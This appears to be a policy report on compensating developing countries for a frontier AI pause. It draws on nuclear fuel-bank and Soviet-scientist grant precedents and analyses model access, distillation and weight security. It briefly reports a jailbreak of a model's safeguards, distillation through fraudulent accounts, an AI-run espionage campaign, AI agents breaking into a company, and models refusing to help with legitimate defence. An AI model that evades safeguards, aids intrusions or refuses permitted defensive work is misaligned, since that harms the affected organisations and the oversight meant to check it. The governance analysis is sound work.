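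The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large power reactor. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from NTI, backed by the investor Warren Buffett. A member of the IAEA can buy from the bank at the market price if politics has interrupted its supply and it can't find another seller. The member must have full safeguards in force, with no unresolved question about whether it has diverted material. It still has to find a company to make the uranium into fuel rods.

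No country is known to have drawn on the bank. This is not necessarily a failure, because the bank is meant as insurance and the commercial market has worked well, with several companies selling enriched uranium. A better test is whether the bank has persuaded countries to give up enrichment, and it is hard to name one that did so because of it.

Many developing countries distrusted the fuel bank. Some early plans would have asked them to give up enrichment permanently while countries that already had large plants kept theirs. Developing countries saw this as an attempt to rewrite Article IV, and feared that a few suppliers would control both the price of fuel and the political conditions for getting it. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among the six countries that abstained when the board voted. The final design met the main objection by letting countries use the bank and still build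 enrichment plants. This made the bank acceptable but also removed much of its value as a restraint.

The safeguards condition weakens the bank further, because the countries most worried about losing their supply are often in a dispute with the big powers, and a dispute about inspections could disqualify them from using it. Iran, the country the bank's promoters had most in mind, continued to enrich uranium.

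Direct bargains have done better in a few places. According to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, the United States got the United Arab Emirates in 2009, and later Taiwan, to promise not to make nuclear fuel as a condition of civilian cooperation. American officials called such a promise the "Gold Standard". In return, the Emirates got access to American nuclear technology, a much more substantial benefit than a guarantee of fuel alone. That access cleared the way for a large order of South Korean reactors that contain some of the technology. The Emirates also got a clause that lets them reopen the terms if the United States offers another Middle Eastern country a better deal.

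### Ranking AI technology by what the recipient can do with it

Technology transfer in AI covers everything from a crop-disease app to the full recipe for a frontier model. The nuclear studies suggest sorting these by what the recipient could do afterwards if it stopped cooperating, and by whether the giver would have any hold over it. From least to most risky for a frontier AI pause, a reasonable order is:

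| What the giver transfers | What the recipient can do afterwards | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that run on the giver's computers | Use them for their intended purpose | Yes, immediately |
| Training for staff who will use and adapt models | Run its own services and fix them when they break | No |
| Data | Improve models for local languages and needs | No |
| Chip-making know-how | After many years, make compute that outsiders may not be able to count | No, though factories need foreign machines and parts |
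| Training methods | Build a better model with whatever compute it has | No |
| Weights of a frontier model | Run it without supervision, alter it and train it further | No |

AI applications are the closest equivalent to the IAEA's radiotherapy projects. A hospital that uses an AI system to read X-rays learns very little about how to train a general model. But the hospital would depend on the giver's computers, much as Ukraine depended on Russian fuel. Recipients would dislike this dependence for the same reason they disliked the fuel bank.

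Staff training is hard to classify as safe or risky because the risk depends heavily on the syllabus. Teaching nurses and programmers to use existing models is nearly harmless, but teaching a small group to run a large training job passes on the methods for training models. Fuhrmann counts the training of nuclear scientists among the kinds of help that raise the risk of weapons, so a payer should look closely at any course that goes beyond using existing models, even if it stops short of large training jobs. A programmer who learns to adapt a model for Swahili speakers gains skills that would be useful in a secret project, but could learn many of them from a downloaded model and free online courses.

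Sharing data requires the same care. A hospital's labelled scans are mainly useful for training models to read scans, and recorded Yoruba speech for training them to process spoken Yoruba. But developers use carefully filtered text and automatically marked practice problems to train general models. They could also use a frontier model's saved outputs to train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation.

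Chip-making know-how is nearly useless in the short run but extremely dangerous in the long run. An advanced factory costs many billions of dollars and takes years to build, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The payer would therefore have plenty of warning and could refuse to sell or service the machines. But a pause might last decades, long enough for a country to build its own chip industry, which is why MIRI's rules on chipmaking equipment are strict.

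Whether weights or training methods are more dangerous to share could depend on how much compute the recipient has. A country with little compute could do more harm with the weights, because someone else has already done the training run and further training can improve the model cheaply. DeepSeek said the computing for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, and that turning it into R1, which was much better at mathematics and programming, cost only about $300,000 more. Neither figure includes research or failed attempts. A country that already has a large hidden cluster might gain more from the methods, since the weights would give it a model no better than those that existed when the pause began. A country that got both could go beyond the frontier with the smallest and least visible training run.

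Sharing open-weight models adds little risk, but a copy is worth little as compensation unless it comes with the computers and engineers to run it.

### Why a training method can undo a limit on computing

A cap on FLOP limits a model's ability only as long as methods stay the same. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That matches the fall of two-thirds a year on which MIRI's draft bases its limits.

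If a method makes training *m* times more efficient, a run of *C* FLOP produces roughly the model that would once have needed *m* × *C* FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, *m* is 3 after one year, 9 after two and 27 after three. A country one, two or three years behind would gain the same factor in efficiency if someone gave it the latest methods.

This makes a large difference to monitoring. Under MIRI's draft, anyone could keep 16 H100 chips undeclared, and a secret training run on them would take about 100 weeks to reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If a transfer advanced the owner's methods by two years, the chips could train an equally capable model in about 11 weeks. A three-year advance would cut that to less than four weeks, and the run would use so few FLOP that only its results would look suspicious.

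A small cluster would probably gain less than this in practice. Some of the known improvements help only in very large runs, and a method that works at one company may depend on software and experience that a written description leaves out. The estimates are also averages over many years, so they are a poor guide to any one technique. But a small cluster would clearly still gain, and even a threefold gain would force the inspectors to look for clusters a third of the size.

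Methods are also the hardest thing on the list to control after the transfer. Inspectors can count chips and seal a cabinet, but they can't check what an engineer remembers, and an engineer can explain the main idea of a training method in an afternoon. To build a bomb, India needed fuel, heavy water and a plutonium plant as well as knowledge, and each took years to obtain or build. By contrast, someone with a good training method and a few undeclared chips needs mostly data and electricity.

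Miller's two restraints largely disappear for training methods. Unlike a reactor, which stands in one place and needs foreign fuel for decades, a training method can't be photographed and needs no supplies from the country that shared it. His reassuring results therefore support offering monitored access to models as compensation. Kroenig's result on sensitive assistance is a better guide to sharing training methods, though the data behind it are weak.

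The giver can also learn about a country's plans from what it asks for. Miller notes that enrichment plants are hard to justify economically for a small power programme, so a request for one attracts suspicion. Similarly, if a government turned down a large package of finished AI applications and insisted on expertise in large-scale training, the giver would have reason to inspect more closely. The government might only want prestige or independence, which are common motives.

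### The case for transfer

Developing countries have serious reasons to ask for technology rather than services. In trade and climate talks, they have long argued that a country that only buys finished products stays dependent on the seller. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China and sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries build up their own AI capabilities. A country with its own engineers can adapt models to languages that foreign companies neglect, judge whether an imported system works on local patients, and keep services running if the supplier loses interest. A pause makes dependence more worrying, because the countries that lead when it starts will stay in the lead until it ends.

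The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, tries to combine this demand with safety. It warns that AI on its present course could leave out billions of people, mostly in what it calls Global Majority countries, roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. It has three parts: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what a country needs before it can use the help, which is sensible because training achieves little if people have no computers to work on afterwards.

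A pause agreement could easily reconcile technology transfer with non-proliferation for most of what poor countries need, such as applications, staff who can maintain them and local data. The two aims conflict for frontier training methods, so the agreement would have to explicitly exclude those from transfer. The NPT left a similar question open. Article IV doesn't mention enrichment, and for more than a decade Iran claimed a right to it while the United States denied that any such right existed.

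A refusal will be easier to accept if it applies to everybody. Countries without nuclear weapons resent the NPT partly because five members kept theirs, and a pause that let American and Chinese companies keep refining their methods in private would invite the same resentment. MIRI's draft partly avoids this by banning the research for its own leading members too. An AI agreement could also copy the Emirates' clause and promise that if one member receives a restricted technology, the others can ask for the same terms. This would add no burden for the payers unless they made an exception, perhaps for a close ally, but the first exception could add a heavy one because every other member could then ask for the same.

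## Research grants for former Soviet weapons scientists

A rule against transferring training methods doesn't address the people who already know them, and a pause would put many of those people out of work. Governments faced a similar problem in 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed. Its weapons institutes had employed between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's auditors. Many suffered large pay cuts. Western governments worried that these scientists would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea, so they offered to pay them for civilian research.

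### How the grants reached scientists

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, and it started work in March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. A sister centre in Kyiv served Ukraine.

A team of scientists wrote a proposal, and their government had to approve it and certify which members had weapons experience. The funders then chose which proposals to support. American officials examined about 1,000 proposals a year for scientific merit and military uses, and recommended rejecting any proposal from a team in which senior weapons scientists were a minority.

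The centres paid the scientists tax-free, into their personal bank accounts, so the project grants served as wages, and the Russian state could take little of the money. An institute could claim no more than 10% of a project's cost for overheads such as heating. Senior scientists got $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. A senior scientist would have earned roughly $2,000 for four and a half months on a project, about twice what an average worker made in a year.

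Between 1994 and 2012 the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) funded 2,764 projects worth $868 million, according to its *Annual Report 2012*. The European Union gave $243 million and the United States $225 million, with smaller sums from Japan, Canada and others. Another $277 million came from "partners", which were mostly other government agencies in the same countries. Grants to 75,180 scientists made up $541 million of the total, an average of about $7,200 each over the whole period. The largest fields were environmental research, biotechnology and physics.

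### What Russian scientists said they would do

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) provides the best evidence on whether the grants worked. It reports a survey of 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied and failed, and 38% had never applied. The atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons.

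About a fifth of the scientists surveyed said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, puts the share at 12% among scientists with Western grants and 25% among the rest. These figures don't quite fit the overall 21% that Ball also gave, since two groups of equal size would average 18.5%. But chance alone would rarely produce a difference of 13 percentage points between groups of about 300 people.

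Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were as willing as their colleagues.

The grants may not have caused the whole gap. A scientist who wins a Western grant probably has better foreign contacts and prospects, and so less reason to consider going to North Korea. However, Ball and Gerber's conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that Russian grants did not reduce willingness to go. If grants merely picked out the more successful scientists, Russian ones should have shown some effect too. Western funders may still have picked people who already liked the West.

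The ISTC spent about $11,500 per scientist, including equipment and overheads. If the grants caused the whole gap, changing one scientist's answer from yes to no would have cost around $89,000. This is cheap if the answers predict what scientists do.

Scientists' survey answers about whether they would consider a job in Iran probably predict poorly whether they would take one. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Some scientists who had thought about leaving may also not have said so, especially if they hoped for another grant. The American government paid for the survey through the same programme that the survey was evaluating.

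The survey also asked about moving abroad, but knowledge can leak in other ways. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argued that the danger increasingly came from foreigners who trained at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998, for example, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. A scientist who truthfully answered that he would never move to Iran could still teach missile design to Iranians at home.

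The survey is decent evidence that Western grants were associated with different attitudes, but weak evidence of how many scientists the grants stopped from working for countries of concern, and nobody has a good count of that. About 300 scientists left Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, for other countries, but *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that no one knows how many went to countries of concern. One former director at a Biopreparat institute offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992 because he was desperate for work.

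### What the auditors found

GAO reported in 2001 that the two science centres were following their own monitoring rules. But 75% of the senior scientists had worked on American-funded projects for four and a half months or less in 2000, and the auditors had no right to ask what they did for the rest of the year. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry had never submitted a proposal, so the programme could not reach their staff. A government running a secret AI project would presumably keep its best people away from the grants in the same way.

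The auditors were harsher about a similar programme at the US Department of Energy, which sent some of its payments through the ISTC. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reviewed 97 projects that had paid about 6,450 scientists, more than half of whom claimed no weapons experience. Some 972 were born in 1970 or later and were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and retain younger scientists and keep their facilities running.

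An earlier audit, from 1999, found that some scientists paid by the department were still helping weapons programmes in Russia and elsewhere, according to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Congress then barred the department from paying anyone currently working on chemical or biological weapons or missiles to deliver them, or anyone who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction. The department evidently still paid some people who had never worked on such weapons.

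The Department of Energy accepted most of the 2007 recommendations but rejected the main one, to reassess whether anyone still needed the programme. The ISTC's own rules had always let projects include people without a weapons background, and laboratory teams need technicians. The ISTC's supporters judged it by the people it had kept busy. *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) credited it with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home and in peaceful research. This is a fair account of where the scientists were, but most of them might have stayed without the grants.

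By 2007, a senior Russian atomic official had told the auditors that the Energy Department's programme was no longer relevant because Russia's economy was strong. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the ISTC, which closed its Moscow office in 2015 and moved to Kazakhstan. A grant of $20 a day, which had been worth a great deal to a Russian physicist in 1995, was worth much less 15 years later.

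### Paying AI developers to do something else

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI warns that even a few of these people could greatly help a project in such a country. It proposes that the coalition fund positions in safer research for former AI developers, which would also make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

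Research grants would only modestly raise the price of recruiting AI developers. Suppose a developer could earn $150,000 in an ordinary software job and gets a research post at $300,000 instead. A government that wants to recruit her would have to offer about $150,000 a year more than before, which is very little for a state trying to build superintelligence. Paying 10,000 people on these terms would cost $3 billion a year, more than three times what the ISTC spent on projects in its first 19 years. The ISTC could support former Soviet scientists for less because their wages had collapsed.

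Interesting work with good colleagues might retain people better than money would. The work would have to be full-time, because a developer on a four-month grant could do anything in the other eight months of the year. MIRI's draft doesn't rely on grants alone. It would also forbid people from member countries to help with banned research anywhere in the world, and those who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. Most of the Russian scientists in the survey approved of controls on weapons researchers working abroad, so such rules need not turn the whole profession against a pause. But *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a second paper from the same survey, found that younger scientists felt less bound by social responsibility, and AI developers tend to be young.

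Most of these posts would go to people in the United States and China. They might reduce opposition to a pause there, but they would do little to compensate anybody else.

### Which research a pause could safely pay for

MIRI's draft restricts research as well as large training runs. The version of *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book behind MIRI's proposal, lists five restricted kinds:

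- better methods for creating frontier models, if they improve capabilities or efficiency
- training spread over many sites, or designed for consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips
- better chip designs

An international office would sort this research into controlled work, which members must monitor and report, and banned work, which they may not do, fund, teach or publish. A grant programme would therefore need the office's approval for any work close to the banned category, and the office could later change which work is banned.

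The ISTC's funders had to make similar judgements. Scientists the programme was meant to support proposed a civilian rocket that could launch several satellites at once. The funders turned it down because the same rocket could carry several warheads.

Training efficiency is the closest equivalent among the subjects a country might propose for AI grants. Reducing the computation needed for training would help a poor university more than almost any other result, and it would help a secret project for the same reason. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A pause should not fund research on training efficiency at all. Article VIII also covers the efficiency of AI "deployment, or use", so it could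 apply to research on running an existing frontier model on cheap phones. That research is much less dangerous, and developing countries would have a good case for an exemption.

Some of the safety research that grants could fund would also make models more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers did much of the early work on it. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Arguably, the method mostly brought out abilities the model already had, but that would not matter to a country trying to get more from a small model. Testing existing models for dangerous behaviour and studying how their weights produce their answers carry less risk, although a good enough understanding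 of the weights might suggest how to build a better model. New ways of training models to behave well deserve the closest review.

Verification tools, such as devices that detect whether a chip is training a model or only running one, hardly advance AI. The ISTC set a precedent for funding such work when it paid for detectors for smuggled nuclear material. One risk is that whoever designs a tool also learns how to defeat it. The coalition could reduce much of this risk by having engineers from several countries test each design and by keeping any weaknesses secret. This is the only research subject that would give the coalition something back for its money, since it would need the tools anyway.

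Grants for local-language models are mostly safe if they pay people to record speech, check translations and adapt an existing model. They are riskier if they fund research on learning a language from less text, because a method that works for Quechua might also work for other AI training. An agency could fund the data and the finished product but require researchers to use approved training methods, as the MIRI draft does for medium-sized runs.

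Narrow models for reading X-rays or spotting crop disease are the safest projects to fund, but the grant terms still have to define "narrow". A medical assistant that could reason about any patient, for example, would be a general model despite its medical use. Biology projects need a separate check, because a model that designs vaccines could help someone design a pathogen even if it does nothing to advance general AI.

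### Countries with few AI researchers

Research grants go mostly to countries with many researchers. Russia received 79% of the ISTC's grants and Tajikistan less than 1%. Tajik scientists received slightly more per person, about $8,400 compared with $7,000 in Russia, but there were only 600 of them, so the country received just $5 million over the period, or less than $300,000 a year.

Suppose a country has 50 people who can do useful AI research. Giving each a grant of $100,000 a year would take $5 million a year, and doubling that budget would mostly double their pay. It might also draw engineers away from hospitals and telephone companies, where the country may need them more. A finance minister seeking compensation for lost growth would consider $5 million a year a very small offer.

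Scholarships could increase the number of researchers over several years if the graduates stayed, but many leading scientists left Russia in the 1990s for top positions in the United States, Europe and elsewhere (Graham 2002). In AI, the American think tank MacroPolo has tracked researchers with papers at a leading conference. Nearly all of those with first degrees from India were working abroad in 2019, and about a fifth were working in India by 2022. India is large and has a big software industry, so it may not be a good guide to Malawi or Bolivia. The sample also leaves out people who work on local problems and don't publish at such conferences.

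Payers and recipients would also want different things from a grant. The countries leading a pause would worry about a researcher who moved to a secret project, but not much about one who took a job at a monitored company in California. The researcher's home country would lose her in both cases. The American auditors objected that grants were helping institutes keep young scientists who might otherwise have emigrated to the West, because that was not what Congress was paying for. For a developing country, keeping those scientists might be the programme's main attraction.

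## Guaranteed access to existing frontier models

A country with 50 AI researchers can put only a small research budget to good use, but its clinics, schools and ministries can all use a finished model. Most of them can already buy access to one. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, sell their main models in most of the world, though not in China, Russia and a few other places. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run an open-weight model without asking permission. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, hundreds of millions of times in total. Clare and colleagues treat this wide availability as a serious objection to benefit sharing, because a programme to spread AI adds little if the market is already spreading it.

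A promise of access therefore has to include something that isn't already for sale. In 2026 it could include more than before, because both companies began withholding some capabilities from the public.

### Who got the restricted models of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to organisations that would use the model for defence. The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* were all American and included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. Over 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, and offered up to $100 million in free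 credits to be shared among participants.

In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. A small country's tax office would fall far short of qualifying.

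The European Union negotiated with Anthropic for weeks on behalf of its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and reached an agreement in early June, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department placed both versions under export controls and barred every foreign national from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

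The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own defences. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on sale could find the same flaws.

Britain asked for an exemption from the ban and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU also had to appeal to the White House because Anthropic could no longer honour its offer. Techzine reports that some Glasswing members kept the older Mythos Preview during the ban, while ENISA learned that it could not join.

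The US government restored access for American organisations first. On 26 June it approved more than 100 of them to use Mythos 5, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), which also quotes a free-speech lawyer complaining that nobody knew how officials had chosen them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before launch, making it the first major model the institute had missed. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that the institute had tested OpenAI's new model only days earlier, so this may have been a single decision and not a policy.

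That new model was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI judged that it could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Unlike Mythos, Astra went on general sale, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced security work at first, and that access for defenders would widen later. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the testers included the US government and some companies that OpenAI declined to name.

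Britain and the EU could easily have afforded these models, but their friendly relations with Washington did not get them the American licence they needed. Developing countries were hardly involved, though some of Glasswing's later members may be located there.

### What the public versions leave out

Countries that did not get access to Mythos lost less than the word "frontier" suggests, because Fable, the public version, uses the same underlying model and differs mostly by refusing certain requests about security and biology. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers the versions available in November 2026, the public model scores 74.6% on a test of scientific research and the restricted one scores 75.3%. A teacher or a tax inspector would probably not notice the difference between the two models.

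A national cyber-defence team certainly would. The safeguards also block legitimate work, because a defender's request to find a flaw looks much like an attacker's. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic's models refused to help with the response, so Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

Even a defence team might gain less from access than it hoped. Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so a country with few engineers would receive a long list of flaws it couldn't fix. Many repairs also reach countries without access. If Microsoft uses Mythos to fix Windows, a ministry in Malawi gets the update anyway. The ministry would need its own access mainly to examine software that nobody else uses, such as a national payments system.

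Access to withheld capabilities therefore suits fairly few governments as compensation for a pause, namely those with capable security agencies. Other countries would mostly want cheap, dependable access to the public versions of the models.

### What a guarantee is worth

Guaranteed access can be valuable because the model is better than the best free alternative, because the guarantee lowers the price, or because it insures the country against losing access, but these reasons do not all apply at once. If the model is already on sale, its advantage over open-weight models is not a benefit of the guarantee, since the country could have bought access anyway.

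Suppose a government gains 100 a year from the best closed model and 80 from the best open-weight one. A subscription to the closed model costs 15 and servers for the open one cost 5, so the net gains are 85 and 75. If the government loses access to the closed model, it uses the open one that year and pays another 20 for the hurried switch, which leaves 55. With a 10% chance of losing access each year, ordinary commercial access is worth 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 55 = 82 on average.

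| Situation | Without a guarantee | With free and secure access | Value of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model not on sale | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| Model on sale, no risk of a cut-off | 85 | 100 | 15 |
| Model on sale, 10% yearly risk of a cut-off | 82 | 100 | 18 |
| Open-weight model has caught up | 95 | 100 | 5 |

The insurance is worth 3 in this example, and more for a country that has built its hospitals around the model and would pay far more than 20 to switch. But the guarantee must be more reliable than an ordinary subscription. If free access carried the same 10% risk, it would be worth 95.5 on average, only 13.5 more than buying the model commercially, and the country would be getting a discount but no insurance.

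Frontier models' advantage over open-weight models is easier to measure in time than in money. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, on an index combining many tests, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, puts the gap on the same index at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It warns that such tests run every model in a simple, standard setup, without the software tools that companies train their models to use.

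The four-month lag is an average over many skills, and it is longer for the capabilities that companies hold back. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) reports that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If Anthropic is right and nobody pauses, a guarantee of access to Mythos signed that month would lose most of its advantage by mid-2027.

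### How a pause changes the advantage

A pause could erase closed models' lead over open-weight models or preserve it for decades, depending on which developers it stops. If the agreement only forbids models better than today's best, developers of open-weight models could keep training until they catch up. At the present lag, that would take about four months, or six to seven for cybersecurity, and perhaps longer if they had been learning from the leaders' new releases. If a country had accepted access to a closed model as its main compensation, anyone would soon be able to download a model about as good.

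By contrast, a limit on the size of training runs, such as the ceiling in MIRI's draft, would mostly preserve the gap that exists on the day of signing, because developers of open-weight models could no longer follow the leaders by training larger models. Plan A's ban on further advanced open-weight models would also preserve the gap.

Guaranteed access is worth more during a pause, but partly because the pause removes the alternative of waiting a few months for a free model of similar quality. The owners of existing models would also face no new competitors, which makes a limit on prices valuable too. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview cost in April, although it is the better model. Competition probably drove some of that fall, and competition would weaken in a pause. The companies could still find cheaper ways to run their models, but they would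 not have to pass on the savings.

Clare and colleagues suggest regional pricing, with lower prices for customers in poorer countries. Drug companies do this with some medicines. An AI seller would have to prevent resale, since an account bought at the lower price would be just as useful to someone in a richer country.

### Distillation through a guaranteed account

Guaranteed access could widen a gap in the limit on training runs. A follower can narrow the lead without training a large new model, because it can use a stronger model's answers to improve an existing open-weight model, a technique called distillation.

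Training a model on another model's output takes little material. In 2025, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, the set would contain 4 billion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per token for each weight the model uses. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, so training it once on the full set would take 6 × 37 billion × 4 billion, or about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the 10^22 FLOP that MIRI's draft allows without permission. Generating the examples at the price of Mythos 5.2 would cost $160,000.

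A model trained this way tends to pick up the skills in the examples more than the stronger model's general ability, and it will usually remain somewhat worse. Companies also often show only a summary of a model's reasoning, which leaves out some of the most useful material. But closing half the gap would still be a large gain for a developer that isn't allowed to train anything bigger.

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers, partly through services that resell access. Google has also reported attempts to copy its models. These claims come from competitors of the accused companies, and outsiders can't easily check them, but distillation works well enough that developers openly use it on their own models.

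A state with a guaranteed allowance wouldn't need fake accounts. It could spread its questions over a hundred hospitals and universities, and the traffic would look much like ordinary heavy use. The guarantee should therefore set a volume proportional to the country's real needs and let the model's owner investigate unusual patterns. It should also ban resale. A country that wants to train a local-language model on a stronger model's answers could apply for permission, the way MIRI's draft handles medium-sized training runs.

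### Hosted, encrypted or open

Most customers use frontier models through hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to the owner's computers and never receive the weights. The owner could instead send encrypted weights to a data centre in the recipient's country, where the chips would decrypt them only inside protected hardware. Or it could publish the weights.

| Form of access | Who can detect misuse | Where the weights could leak | Who can end it |
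|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the owner | The owner | The owner's own sites | The owner or its government, within hours |
| Encrypted weights, hosted locally | The owner, if the local system sends reports | Every extra site | Whoever controls the keys |
| Open weights | Nobody | Nothing left to leak | Nobody |

Hosted access helps the owner catch misuse. The laboratories have regularly reported banning criminals and state-backed hackers since 2025. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign in which Claude did most of the work, and attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group. Anthropic could see the campaign because it ran on Anthropic's own system. Safeguards built into the model also help, but they are imperfect. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round limits on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the previous model.

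The monitoring that catches hackers also lets a foreign company read a government's requests. Anthropic keeps the data of Mythos users for 30 days by default. It is preparing a system that would run automatic checks on records stored on the customer's own computers, so Anthropic wouldn't need to keep them. This would make hosted access more attractive to a foreign ministry, though the ministry would still have to trust software it didn't write.

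Encrypted local hosting would keep users' requests in the country and prevent outages when an undersea cable breaks. It requires a suitable data centre, which many developing countries lack. It also gives thieves more places to steal the weights from. If each site had a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, 50 sites would have a 1 − 0.99^50 chance of at least one theft, or about 40%, and one theft is enough because the thief can make copies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described tighter security for their weights since 2025, including limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. A company cannot supervise a data centre in another country nearly as closely as its own systems.

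The protected hardware isn't strong enough to make up for this. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a government hosting the model would have. If a model is dangerous in the wrong hands, local hosting is reasonable only where the giver would trust the host with the weights.

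Open weights give recipients the most secure access but leave the provider with the least control. Users can train the safeguards away, usually at low cost, and the provider can't correct a mistake. This matters little for a model no better than the ones people can already download, but releasing the weights of Mythos would give every attacker in the world the same tools.

Hosted access is the easiest of these options to withdraw, which makes it the safest for the payer to offer but the least valuable to the recipient, who has seen how quickly it can be cut off. A payer who offers it as compensation needs a way to make the promise believable.

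### Vaccines that arrived late

The COVID-19 pandemic tested a similar promise. In 2020 the World Health Organization and two vaccine organisations set up COVAX to buy vaccines for countries that might otherwise have to wait. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It reached 1 billion in mid-January 2022 and had delivered nearly 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023.

Much of COVAX's early supply was supposed to come from the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer. In March 2021, as infections surged in India, the government halted most vaccine exports. In mid-May the head of UNICEF said that COVAX was about to deliver its 65 millionth dose when it should have been delivering its 170 millionth. Exports to COVAX resumed only in November. COVAX had a contract with the Serum Institute, but the Indian government could still block the exports.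 ENISA ran into a similar problem with Mythos five years later.

India was only one cause. Rich countries had signed contracts directly with manufacturers and bought most of the early doses while COVAX was still raising money. Many donated doses then arrived too close to their expiry date, and in December 2021 alone poorer countries turned down more than 100 million.

Cash did not clearly work better. The African Union arranged its own purchase of Johnson & Johnson vaccine in 2021 and also had to wait for deliveries. A factory in South Africa was filling vials of that vaccine, but the company sent some of them to Europe under a contract in which South Africa had reportedly given up the right to restrict exports. Hosting the factory did not help South Africa without control over where the vials went. Similarly, hosting a data centre that runs a frontier model would not help a country if someone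 else controlled access to the model.

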